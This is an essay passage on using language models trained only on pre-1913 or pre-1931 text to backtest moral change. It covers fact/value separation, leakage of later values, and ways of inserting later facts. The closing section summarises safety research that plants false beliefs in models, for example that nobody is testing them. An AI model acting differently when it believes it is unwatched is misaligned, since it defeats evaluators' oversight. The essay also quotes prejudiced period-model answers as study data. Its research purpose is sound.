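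But the reader has to understand the number. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends a version of it for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. The tester is in a similar position. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularized the 5% threshold for significance only in 1925, so it isn't in the 1913 model's training texts. At some point the tester will have to write "probably" or "little difference", and deciding when to use those words also requires a threshold.

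Raw counts can also depend on judgment. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas describes three examinations of the same set of microscope slides. The slides came from a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. A pathologist re-examined the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three examinations gave different numbers of tumors. The seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus.

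A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless risks leaving the public exposed to a poison, but counting them all as cancer risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would have helped, but an expert would still have recognized other signs of poisoning in the livers of the most heavily dosed rats. A tester who asked an outsider to compile F without revealing its purpose would have a similar problem, because almost any modern writer can see which side a fact about plantations supports.

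### Why is someone telling me this?

In an old joke, a ship's mate writes in the log that the captain was sober today. The entry is true and contains no criticism, but readers conclude that the captain is usually drunk. They assume the writer had a reason for mentioning the fact, and they infer what it was.

A model told that employed mothers' children did as well as others could make the same kind of inference. It could infer that somebody must have doubted this and that the finding was gathered in reply. People who want wives to stay at home rarely collect figures showing this, so the writer probably disagrees with them. The model was also trained on many essays in which figures lead up to a conclusion, and it may supply the conclusion even when the tester has left it out.

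The tester can weaken the hint by mixing the finding with evidence on both sides and with irrelevant facts, perhaps in an almanac. Some of the hint will remain, because the school marks of employed mothers' children would stand out in an almanac beside tides and wheat prices.

### Can anyone take a thick term apart?

Replacing "abused" with "struck at least once a week" assumes that the description in a thick term can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn think this is possible, at least in principle. Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams think that in many thick terms the two can't be separated. If they are right, it may be impossible to restate some findings neutrally.

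The debate grew partly out of Philippa Foot's argument about the word "rude". Foot held that if you accept that a remark caused offense by showing a lack of respect, you cannot consistently deny that it was rude. If calling it rude also condemns it, then the condemnation follows logically from a plain fact. If the argument applies generally, there are some facts a tester could not supply without also supplying the verdict.

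The usual answer to Foot relies on words whose values the speaker rejects. If the same pattern held for "lewd", an overt sexual display would be lewd by definition and therefore bad, so anyone who admitted that a dance was an overt sexual display would have to condemn it. But many people admit this without condemning the dance, and they don't seem to contradict themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, at most, they must accept that the dance was lewd in some non-evaluative sense. Blackburn uses tone of voice to separate description from evaluation in the same way. If teenagers begin to say "fat" with a sneer, anyone can still tell which people they mean without sneering too.

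Some of the words a period model knows can be used to state later findings without a verdict. Writers of 1913 often used "miscegenation" with disgust, but researchers could later count the children of interracial marriages without sharing the disgust, though somebody still had to decide who belonged to which race. This works badly for "degenerate", which writers of the time applied to drunkards, paupers, epileptics, criminals and modern painters. They grouped these people together mainly because they disapproved of them and believed a false theory of hereditary decline. A tester couldn't tell the model whether the number of degenerates had risen or fallen since 1913, because without the theory and the disapproval there is nothing definite to count.

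Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, uses the word "cruel" to argue against separating description from evaluation. Hare had suggested that the word describes something like "causing deep suffering". But surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel. And someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from developing their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thinks nobody can say what "cruel" describes without using that word or a synonym. A person must be able to take up, at least in imagination, the point of view from which cruelty matters in order to apply the word with any skill.

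Suppose a tester wants to tell the 1800 model how cruel the Jamaican estates were. A count of floggings leaves out the owner who sells a six-year-old away from her mother without striking anyone. A measure of pain would include the estate's surgeon, who causes pain by treating patients. So Putnam seems right that no purely descriptive phrase picks out the same events as "cruel". But the tester doesn't need one, because they can report the flogging and the sale separately and leave the choice of word to the model.

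This solution keeps the tester's values out of the wording, but they still affect the selection, because the tester has to use their own sense of cruelty to decide which events to report. It is also impractical for describing thousands of events, because summarizing them requires a category.

John McDowell goes further than Putnam's example, doubting that an outsider who could not make sense of a community's moral outlook could learn to apply its words correctly to new cases. If the correct uses of "lewd" have nothing in common except that the insiders' outlook groups them together, a plain definition won't help. Language models give some reason to question this. A modern model can probably apply "lewd" much as an Edwardian magistrate would, having learned from usage alone, but it is hard to say whether that amounts to imagining the magistrate's point of view.

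The claim that the things an evaluative word applies to share no plain feature also has an unwelcome consequence. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are truly inseparable must accept this claim, and must then accept particularism, roughly the view that no feature of an act always counts morally in the same direction. Stephan Burton offers a compromise that avoids this. On his analysis, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This approach, which fits "cruel" fairly well, keeps the description and the evaluation separate, but a reader still needs moral judgment to tell which instances count.

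Hare and Putnam also disagree about a schoolroom story that bears on how to read a model's answers. A boy punches another boy for spitting in his face, and the teacher tells him the punch was rude. The boy later concedes, grinning, that it was. Hare takes this to show that a person can accept the description without disapproving. Putnam replies that the boy may think rudeness is bad but was deserved in this case, which is why the remark is worth making.

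Either Putnam's or Hare's reading could fit a period model that calls flogging cruel and still defends slavery. If Putnam's fits, the model already counts cruelty against slavery but gives more weight to something else, such as the ruin it predicts from emancipation. Evidence that the ruin never came could then change its verdict without giving it new values. If Hare's fits, the model uses "cruel" only as a descriptive label, and the same evidence is less likely to change its verdict.

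### Emancipation at four levels

Claims about the outcome of emancipation in Jamaica show where values enter as statements become more ambitious. The table starts with two true measurements of the island and moves from each to a moral verdict.

| Level | Starting from sugar | Starting from people |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Britain imported 39% less Jamaican sugar a year in 1849–1851 than in 1836–1838. | Census takers counted 17% more people in Jamaica in 1861 than in 1844. |
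| Causal claim | Emancipation cut sugar output because freed people left the estates. | Emancipation let the population grow because planters could no longer work people to death. |
| Success or failure | The experiment failed. | The experiment succeeded. |
| Moral verdict | Parliament should not have freed the slaves. | Parliament was right to free the slaves. |

The first openly evaluative words are "failed" and "succeeded", so a filter for loaded words would pass most of what comes before them. But somebody's values have usually already shaped the top row, through the choice of which figure to report. A reader who learns only about the sugar has one measure of how things went, and by that measure they went badly. The figure is accurate and the sentence contains no judgment, but it leaves out what happened to the people and gives no sign of the omission.

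In this case, the same cause can even move the measures in opposite directions. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) examines 14 British sugar colonies between 1838 and 1913. While sugar was profitable, white planters used their power over legislatures, courts and police to stop former slaves from earning a living outside the plantations, which kept wages low. As sugar prices fell, planters had less money for coercion and less to gain from it, so they coerced workers less and wages rose. If this is right, the falling prices that made the export figures look like a record of failure also helped to raise workers' pay.

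A tester can't always correct the slant by adding the missing measure, because it may not exist. From 1817, slave registers in Jamaica recorded births and deaths because owners had to account for their property. The registers ended with slavery, and the island's government began registering everyone's births and deaths only in 1878. Customs officers recorded sugar throughout. The number of mothers who lived with their own children before and after 1838 would reveal much about what freedom meant to people, but customs officers did not record it. If F contains only well-documented facts, it reflects the priorities of the people who kept the records.

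In the next row, the choice of cause can introduce a value judgment. The end of forced labor, spare land, rents that some planters set above wages, and the loss of tariff protection all affected Jamaican sugar output. "Output fell because freed people left" and "output fell because planters drove them out" may both be partly true, but each treats one party's conduct as the disturbance and the other's as normal. A tester can avoid this by stating what would have happened otherwise, for example that exports in 1850 would have been higher if slavery had continued. Nobody can be certain of such a claim, but a planter and an abolitionist could agree on it.

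"Failed" and "succeeded" need a standard, and writers often leave it out. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, dates the decline of Caribbean sugar from emancipation and describes the industry as "highly prized" in the century before, but doesn't say who prized it. In March 1862, a writer in The Atlantic Monthly expected emancipation to fail as a way of supplying the world with goods. The writer then asked readers to imagine that an Algerian pirate had captured them and made them grow cotton under the lash for fifteen years, and asked how strongly they would feel obliged to grow more cotton once they were freed and given a small farm in the mountains. The writer was challenging the use of output as the standard, while leaving the prediction about output in place.

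Historians often combine several levels in one sentence. *Emancipation to Indenture* argues that Britain's wider campaign against slavery would have suffered badly if its free sugar colonies had failed. It therefore calls the shipping of indentured laborers to the Caribbean a "vital, if disagreeable" support for a "basically humane" policy. Much of this could be rewritten for F as "If sugar output in the free colonies had collapsed, other countries would have been less likely to abolish slavery." This causal claim is either true or false, and someone who thinks indenture was a disgrace could accept it. A tester should leave out the rest, which is the historian's judgment that the end was worth the means.

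### Concepts the reader does not have

Some findings use concepts that the period reader lacks. An English reader in 1800 knew of sodomy as a sin and a capital crime that any man might commit. Londoners had long used the word "molly" for men who met other men in certain taverns, so the idea that such men were a distinct type wasn't entirely new. But the reader had no general category of sexual orientation, under which everybody has a lasting pattern of attraction and most people's happens to be toward the other sex.

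Suppose the tester wants to give this reader Evelyn Hooker's finding that expert judges could not tell homosexual men from other men by their personality tests. The tester would have trouble finding a neutral phrase for the homosexual men. "Men who practice sodomy" brings in the crime, and "men who feel toward men the love that most men feel toward women" brings in a comparison with marriage.

Part of what the tester has to explain is factual. Some people are attracted only to their own sex, for life, and did not choose to be. This belongs in F, and if the reader's verdict changes on learning it, the facts have changed it. But the concept also treats this attraction and attraction to the opposite sex as two varieties of one thing. That grouping doesn't imply that the two deserve the same treatment, though it makes different treatment seem to need a reason. Someone who sorts desires into lawful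 and unlawful would group them differently and wouldn't feel that need.

The history of the word "homosexual" suggests that having a concept does not settle how to evaluate what it describes. The writer Karl Maria Kertbeny coined the word in the late 1860s while campaigning against laws that punished sex between men. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing soon used it for a disease. They agreed fairly well on whom it described but disagreed about whether anything was wrong with those people.

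Bernard Williams thought it important that people can understand a moral concept without adopting it. In *Reply to Simon Blackburn*, he describes this as an "ethnographic stance", in which an observer uses imagination to grasp a society's ethical ideas from the inside. A tester could ask the 1800 model to take this stance toward the present by explaining sexual orientation as an idea that people in another country use. If the model then applies the idea correctly to new cases and still condemns the conduct, it has learned the concept without the approval. The tester could also ask for a verdict after explaining the concept but before giving any findings, to see how much of any change in the verdict comes from the explanation alone.

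"Sexual harassment", a phrase activists began using in 1975, is harder to explain neutrally. A 1913 reader deciding whether married women should take jobs might well want to know how often it happens. The tester could define it as sexual attention at work that the worker does not want. That definition contains no openly evaluative word, since whether she wants the attention is a fact about her. But many readers in 1913 would have sorted the same incidents by whether the man had behaved like a gentleman and whether the woman was respectable. A tester who sorts them by what the woman wanted is already treating her wishes as what matters.

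### Which values have to stay out?

A tester might accept all of this and reply that F only has to be free of the verdict under test, not of every value. Putnam points out that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence whenever they choose between theories. If those values came in with the facts about Jamaica, they would do no harm, since planters and abolitionists both wanted accurate, coherent accounts.

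Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles for values makes this reply more exact. A value plays a direct role when it decides a question by itself, as when scientists refuse to experiment on people without their consent. It plays an indirect role when it only affects how much risk of error to accept. Douglas thinks the indirect role is unavoidable within science, but objects to researchers who see something in the data because they want to see it. If Provine was right about the geneticists who declared race crossing harmless after the war, their revulsion at the Nazis played a direct role, and their statement should stay out of F. A later count of births can go in if the tester reports the sample and its uncertainty, even though someone's values affected what sample size seemed large enough.

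F has to exclude both the verdict and any value new to the model that would lead it to the verdict once it had the facts. For example, a passage could avoid saying that slavery was wrong and still take for granted that every person's interests count equally. A model that absorbed that assumption would need very little evidence to condemn slavery.

One way to check a sentence is to ask what a defender of the period's view would have to give up to accept it. A planter could accept that most slave populations in the British Caribbean were shrinking. This might embarrass him, and he would have to give up some of his beliefs, but none of his values. He would have to give up some of his values to accept that planters denied slaves their rights. "Slaves worked without pay" is somewhere in between, because he might admit that it was true but object that nobody speaks of paying a slave.

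The same check works less well on the list as a whole, because every sentence in a slanted list can pass. Anderson requires that everyone affected by an experiment in living help to design it and interpret its results, because she thinks this makes people more likely to correct their moral biases. For F, this would mean including the measures freed people themselves used to judge freedom, such as land, wages and family, alongside the planters' exports. A reader in 1800 might say that including those measures takes the slaves' side, but the list can include them without asserting that freed people's lives matter more than sugar, or matter at all, and the model can still ignore those measures.

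This is probably good enough when the disagreement depends on a prediction that both sides would recognize as relevant, such as whether freed people would starve or whether employed mothers' children would suffer. It is not enough when the question is which considerations should count at all. If a tester asks the 1913 model whether a wife's own wish to work is any reason to let her, the tester can tell it how many wives wanted jobs, but that figure is relevant only if such a wish is a reason.

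## What do existing period models know, and have later values already leaked in?

A backtest assumes that the period model starts with the values of its period. If later values have already leaked in, a tester can't tell whether a modern-sounding verdict came from reflection, from the supplied facts, or from contamination in the training text. Developers have found later facts in several period models, but later values are much harder to look for.

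### The models a tester could use

The table lists five candidates. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a piece of one.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
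| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion Chinese characters | 1840 |

Luo and colleagues took nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text from books in Harvard Library's collections. Levine and colleagues gathered a wider mix for Talkie, including newspapers, patents and case law. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B as a family of models with different cutoffs, so a tester could ask each one the same question. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 and has used it for experiments in physics. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes the only one of the five that isn't in English. The model can continue a passage of classical Chinese, but Liu has not trained it to answer questions.

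Starting from a modern model would be cheaper, and modern models reason far better. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues made historical models this way, by further training modern ones on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Such a model can learn to write like a Victorian, but the further training may hide its modern hindsight without removing it.

Telling a modern model to forget doesn't work reliably either. Yakura and colleagues cite *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), in which Gao, Zhang and colleagues told modern models to behave as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. The instruction worked worst when the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't ask about directly. Moral questions are often like this. A model told to forget everything since 1913 may avoid mentioning the women's movement of the 1970s, but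 its opinion of working wives still comes partly from texts the movement influenced.

### Two tests for leaked facts

Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines, to test whether period models keep to their cutoffs. Their first measure is how surprising a model finds a short description of each event. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and a less probable text takes more bits to encode. Dividing by the length of the text gives bits per byte:

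surprise = −log₂ P(description) / number of bytes in the description

For the base version of TypewriterLM, which has had no chat training, surprise averages 1.24 bits per byte (roughly one letter of English) on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on descriptions of later events. For Talkie's base version, the figure rises from 1.14 to about 1.6. For a modern model, it stays fairly flat across the decades.

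These figures are good evidence that most information about the later world is missing from the training text. But they are averages over hundreds of events, so they would barely change if the training text covered a few dozen of those events.

Liu tested how a measure of this kind responds to later text. Using histories compiled after the cutoff, Liu compared a model's surprise at events after 1840 with its surprise at events up to 1820, with a modern model as the baseline. A score of 1 means later events are no more surprising than earlier ones. A small model trained on the pre-1840 texts scored 1.33. A second model scored 1.16 when later court records and some later books made up only 2.7% of its training text. The measure is therefore fairly sensitive to leakage on that scale, but leaks that survive careful cleaning are usually much smaller.

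The second measure is recall. Luo and colleagues describe an event, ask the model what it was and when it happened, and have a modern model grade the reply. The strict criterion requires the correct year and some correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed one doesn't require the year. They used 1,744 events that the modern model could identify. The table gives the percentage that each chat-trained model recalled. TypewriterLM appears twice because it has two chat versions, one trained on 1,030 examples and one on 287,860.

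| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, smaller chat set | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low figures for later events probably understate how many of those events leaked into the training text. TypewriterLM with the larger chat set met the strict criterion for only about one in sixteen events before its cutoff, though its training text presumably covered most of them, so it would fail to recall most leaked events too. It met the strict criterion for one of 1,168 later events, which at that rate suggests that about sixteen were in the training text. The relaxed figures suggest about thirty-five. These estimates are rough, and the true numbers are higher if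 leaked events get thinner coverage than ordinary ones.

Three of the models contain later material that these tests largely missed. Talkie recalled no later event by the strict criterion, but Levine and colleagues report that it contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though they filtered its training text for anachronisms. Hla's page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version of GPT-1900, notes that the standard version includes some text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues measured the standard version's surprise and still found the usual rise after the cutoff.

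Liu's case is the best documented, because Liu searched the training text as well as testing the model. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the *Collected Works of Liang Qichao*, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. When Liu prompted the resulting model to continue a phrase about the "fire-wheel carriage", it wrote that this was what people now call a train. After Liu redated and cleaned the books, the new model wrote that the carriage got its name from the force of fire.

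Liu then searched the cleaned text for signs of later writing, using signs that the cleaning rules had not relied on. At least four whole books appeared to date from after 1840, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed this. Liu's explanation is that a small amount of contamination is hard to detect when the model knows little about the period.

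The makers of Ranke-4B also worry about leakage. Göttlich, a member of the team, called it "one of our fears" in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). The team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones. The second rule is sensible, but it works only if the latest date is in the catalog.

### How the Civil Rights Act got into a 1913 model

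When Luo and colleagues asked the first version of TypewriterLM about an act that abolished segregation in the United States, it gave the year of the Civil Rights Act, 1964, and added that the act had "expanded freedom of choice by eliminating barriers" to social services and schools.

They traced the answer to a probable source, a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. Their filter used one main date for each source. For an ordinary book this is the year of printing, but for a series it may be the year the series began. The *Journal* began in 1789, so a volume printed after 1964 could pass as an eighteenth-century work. The same fault let in a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The model probably learned from that volume that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The current version of TypewriterLM does not reproduce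 the answer about the Civil Rights Act exactly.

The passage in the *Journal* credits Martin Luther King Jr. and those who joined him with bringing about the act. The model's answer also presents the act as a gain in freedom, although many congressmen of 1964 called it an attack on freedom. The model seems to have learned an attitude along with the fact, but HISTORY-EVENT scores only the fact. If the volume had praised racial equality without mentioning any law or date, the test would not have detected a leak.

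Luo and colleagues acknowledge that post-1913 social values may have leaked in without being detected by their tests. They say such values are difficult to detect because someone has to elicit particular responses and judge them. Opinions also don't have reliable dates. If a model with a 1913 cutoff mentions 1964, it has a leak. But if its output supports a wife taking a job, that view may have come from Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who argued for women's economic independence in 1898. Most opinions that later became common already had a few defenders at the cutoff. Leakage would make a model express such opinions more often than a clean model would, but nobody has a clean model for comparison.

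A tester could partly solve this problem by removing a suspect group of documents, such as all long-running series, and training the model again. If the retrained model approved of the wife's job much less often, those documents probably caused the approval. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and this method works only for documents that somebody already suspects.

### Modern teachers

A base model continues the text it is given, so its makers have to train it further before it can hold a conversation. Ordinary chat training uses modern questions and answers, which would undo much of the effort to keep modern material out.

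Levine and colleagues began Talkie's chat training with pairs of requests and replies made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Next they had Talkie respond to machine-written prompts, used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the responses, and trained Talkie toward the ones Claude judged better. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

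Claude was judging only whether Talkie followed instructions. But a judge model may rate an answer as less helpful because it is bigoted, and the training would then reward a change of opinion. Levine and colleagues accept that this method inevitably makes the model's behavior anachronistic. Their clearest example is a change in style: an earlier version spoke in lists after the training. They hope to use period models as judges in the future.

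Talkie's makers have published three models under the account talkie-lm: the base version, the chat version, and a "twin" with the same design that was trained on modern web text. A tester could look for a moral effect of chat training by asking all three the same moral questions. If the chat version's verdicts were closer to the twin's than the base version's were, this would suggest that chat training had moved its values toward the present. The comparison would not reveal any later values that the base version had already absorbed.

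The page for one variant of Hla's GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, says that its chat data of 32,489 conversations excludes strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". The last phrase could mean judgments that don't fit the period, in which case the filter guards against leakage. It could also mean judgments typical of the period that seem inappropriate now. Either way, Hla meant the variant for physics, and it is a poor choice for a moral backtest because its refusal to condemn or defend something would reflect the filter more than nineteenth-century values.

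For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of leakage with a method they call lexical grounding. Each reply in the chat data comes from a passage printed before the cutoff. If p is the passage, every word of the reply must belong to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words, such as "the" and "this". Any number in the reply must appear in the passage too. A program discards replies that break these rules, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 replies, and people checked them. For the larger set, Luo and colleagues trained their own 1913 model to write the questions.

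Lexical grounding keeps out modern vocabulary, such as "gender roles", and the assumptions that come with it. It does much less to control what a reply says. Deleting "not" from "a wife ought not to leave her home for wages" reverses the meaning without adding a word. A modern model also ranked the replies for quality, so it could have favored the more agreeable ones. Still, these influences are weaker than having Claude judge the model's own answers throughout training.

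The loss in ability seems modest. On 376 prompts suited to old models, a modern judge preferred the version of TypewriterLM with the smaller chat set 46.5% of the time over GPT-1900, which had learned from replies that modern models wrote freely.

### What Talkie says about right and wrong

Yakura and colleagues have produced the most direct evidence so far about a period model's moral views. They needed to know what Talkie would say because people in their experiment had to predict its answers. They took old survey questions, mostly from Gallup, and turned each into an unfinished sentence that left out the verdict. Gallup's 1936 question about married women became a sentence about a wife "taking a paying job when her husband can already support the household". A question about whether sex before marriage is wrong became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is".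 Because the prompt left out the word "wrong", any moral language had to come from the model.

Small changes in wording affected Talkie's answers. It took "end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth, so the researchers wrote "deliberately end a pregnancy" instead. When they added "because" to get a reason, it tended to repeat its verdict. An instruction to avoid circular reasoning did not help, and some of the instruction's words appeared in the answers. Starting a new sentence after the verdict with "The reason is that" worked.

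The paper quotes three of Talkie's answers, but not the one about married women's work. Two defend the death penalty and spanking, and the third calls marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The researchers chose one answer for each question from about 25 attempts, partly for coherence and for how easily a participant could guess it, so the published answers are probably clearer than Talkie's typical ones. The researchers did not edit the answers or choose them for the side they took.

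Talkie took the opposite side from GPT-5.5, the modern model in the experiment, on ten of the twelve questions, so later values have not completely replaced the older ones. The comparison uses majority verdicts, so it would not detect a smaller shift, such as approval rising from 5% to 20% of attempts.

The comparison with polls is less informative. Eight of the twelve questions came from Gallup, and Talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin flips would do at least that well 36% of the time. Yakura and colleagues also report the result without the abortion question, because the 1962 poll asked about a particular case and their question was general. Without that question, agreement is five out of seven, which coin flips would match or beat 23% of the time.

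Even perfect agreement between Talkie and the polls would not prove much, since all the polls were taken after Talkie's cutoff, some of them decades after. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because Talkie might have absorbed later values, or the people who wrote books and newspapers before 1931 might have disagreed with the people Gallup interviewed. Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on the model's "voice", not as a test of what people in its period believed.

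It also matters which version of Talkie gave the answers, because Claude's preferences could have affected them only if they came from the instruction-tuned version. The paper's account of how the researchers collected the answers says that the model had no instruction tuning, but elsewhere the paper says that the experiment used the instruction-tuned version.

### Are these models able to reflect?

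Even a clean model might reason too poorly for a backtest. Luo and colleagues gave several models two standard multiple-choice tests. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has grade-school science questions, split into an easier and a harder set. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | ARC, easier | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
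|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM does little better than guessing on the harder science questions. Talkie, the strongest period model in the table, scores about the same on HellaSwag as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters.

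Part of the gap between period and modern models comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some HellaSwag questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's dropped from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the difference between Talkie and its modern twin.

Bad transcription is another cause, because the software that turns images of old pages into text makes many mistakes. In one experiment, models trained on its raw output learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The present limits may therefore be temporary.

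Reflection is hard to test on current period models. A model that has trouble giving a reason distinct from its verdict may write several paragraphs that look like reflection but have no connection to its final answer. Its verdict after reflection, J(m, ∅, r), would then differ from its immediate verdict only by chance. If the model still opposed the married woman's job, the tester would have learned nothing about how better reasoning affects the values of 1913.

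A tester should first check whether the model can find contradictions that have nothing to do with the moral question. For example, the tester could give it a will that leaves the same house to two people and ask what is wrong. If the model can't do this reliably, asking it to examine its views on marriage is pointless.

People could do some of a period model's reasoning for it. Participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment often pointed out to Talkie that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups differently. The researchers were studying the participants, so they did not measure whether Talkie changed its verdicts. Such help could make reflection easier, but the helper chooses which inconsistencies to raise. A modern helper will notice the conflict between equality and racial prejudice sooner than, for example, one between easy divorce and the duty to keep promises.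 The helper may therefore steer the model toward modern conclusions without stating any.

### Whose writing is missing

TypewriterLM's cutoff is 1913, but most of its text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so the values in its output may be closer to those of 1870 than to those of 1913. The model would then appear further from the later consensus than readers in 1913 were. A small leak of later values could go unnoticed because it would only move the output toward the opinions of 1913.

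The text also comes from a narrow group of writers. Luo and colleagues note that it centers on the United States and Britain, leaving out other English-speaking regions and all other languages. Most of it comes from books that a university library kept, and the researchers discarded books that had transcribed badly. Records of London's main criminal court preserve some speech by poor people but make up only 0.07% of the text. The corpus has no newspaper collection, so it probably lacks most of the runaway-slave advertisements that contradict the claim that slaves were contented. Talkie includes newspapers and may do better here.

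Lüshi-1840's text has a different slant, toward official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scriptures. Liu also excluded 825 books because nobody could date them, which removed more of the poorly documented kinds of writing.

Yakura and colleagues describe a period model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and warn against treating it as a sample of what people believed. Many wives who worked in mills or took in laundry before 1913 never published anything. TypewriterLM's initial answer to whether such a woman should have her job comes mainly from the views of people whose books reached Harvard. Careful reflection on those views would improve them without adding hers.

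## How can later facts be put into a period model, and what comes with them?

Suppose a tester has a reasonably clean 1913 model and wants to give it the plainly worded finding that children whose mothers had paid jobs did about as well at school as other children. The tester can state the finding in the prompt. They can also use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of machine-written documents that present the finding as true. Or they can train it further on real texts from after 1913 and hope it picks up the finding there.

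The best studies of the first two methods used modern models and mostly false claims, because researchers developed the methods for AI safety, for example to make a model believe that nobody is testing it. Applying the results to period models and true claims is therefore an extrapolation. In these studies, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

### Stating facts in the prompt

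Stating a later fact in the prompt leaves the model unchanged, and the tester can undo the prompt's effect by starting a new conversation. But the model may not treat the statement as true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by putting 24 false facts into prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, a modern model. Some concerned recent events, while others were as implausible as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 prompts that were as convincing as possible, and used the best one. The prompted model applied most of the facts in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on them indirectly. But it often abandoned them when told to examine its beliefs critically, or when a second model argued against them over four turns.

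This is a problem for a backtest because careful reflection includes examining one's beliefs, so the 1913 model might drop the finding about schoolchildren as soon as it reflects.

A period model might hold later facts more firmly than this, since its training text contains no school results that contradict them. But the text does contain many predictions that such children would suffer, and true history can seem unlikely in advance. For facts dated after Llama's cutoff, Slocum and colleagues took newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and invented versions in which they had not happened. The original model already tended to favor the invented versions.

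Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe whatever appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They used modern models to generate thousands of false facts, along with documents such as news articles and textbook passages written as if each fact were true. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small modern model, on these documents, with the relevant fact in the tag before each one. To test the model, they put new facts in the tag and asked questions that depended on them. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

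On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts.

The model had trouble with facts dated after its cutoff. When the researchers asked it to use them in tasks, inferences and estimates, it did worse than a model trained on documents about each fact. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no prior knowledge of these events, so it attributed the facts to its prompt. Every later fact given to a period model also postdates its cutoff.

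This may matter less for a backtest than for their purposes. They wanted the model to treat a fact in the prompt as its own knowledge, so they counted an answer as a failure if it used a phrase like "the provided facts state". But a reader in 1913 could cite a report on schoolchildren and still believe it. Even a conditional answer would be useful, for example that a wife may take a job if her children really do as well as other children.

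Worse, the model might treat the facts as an instruction and go along with them. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the new facts, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of its apparent belief was just following the tag. A period model that does this might also go along with whatever verdict the facts seem to support.

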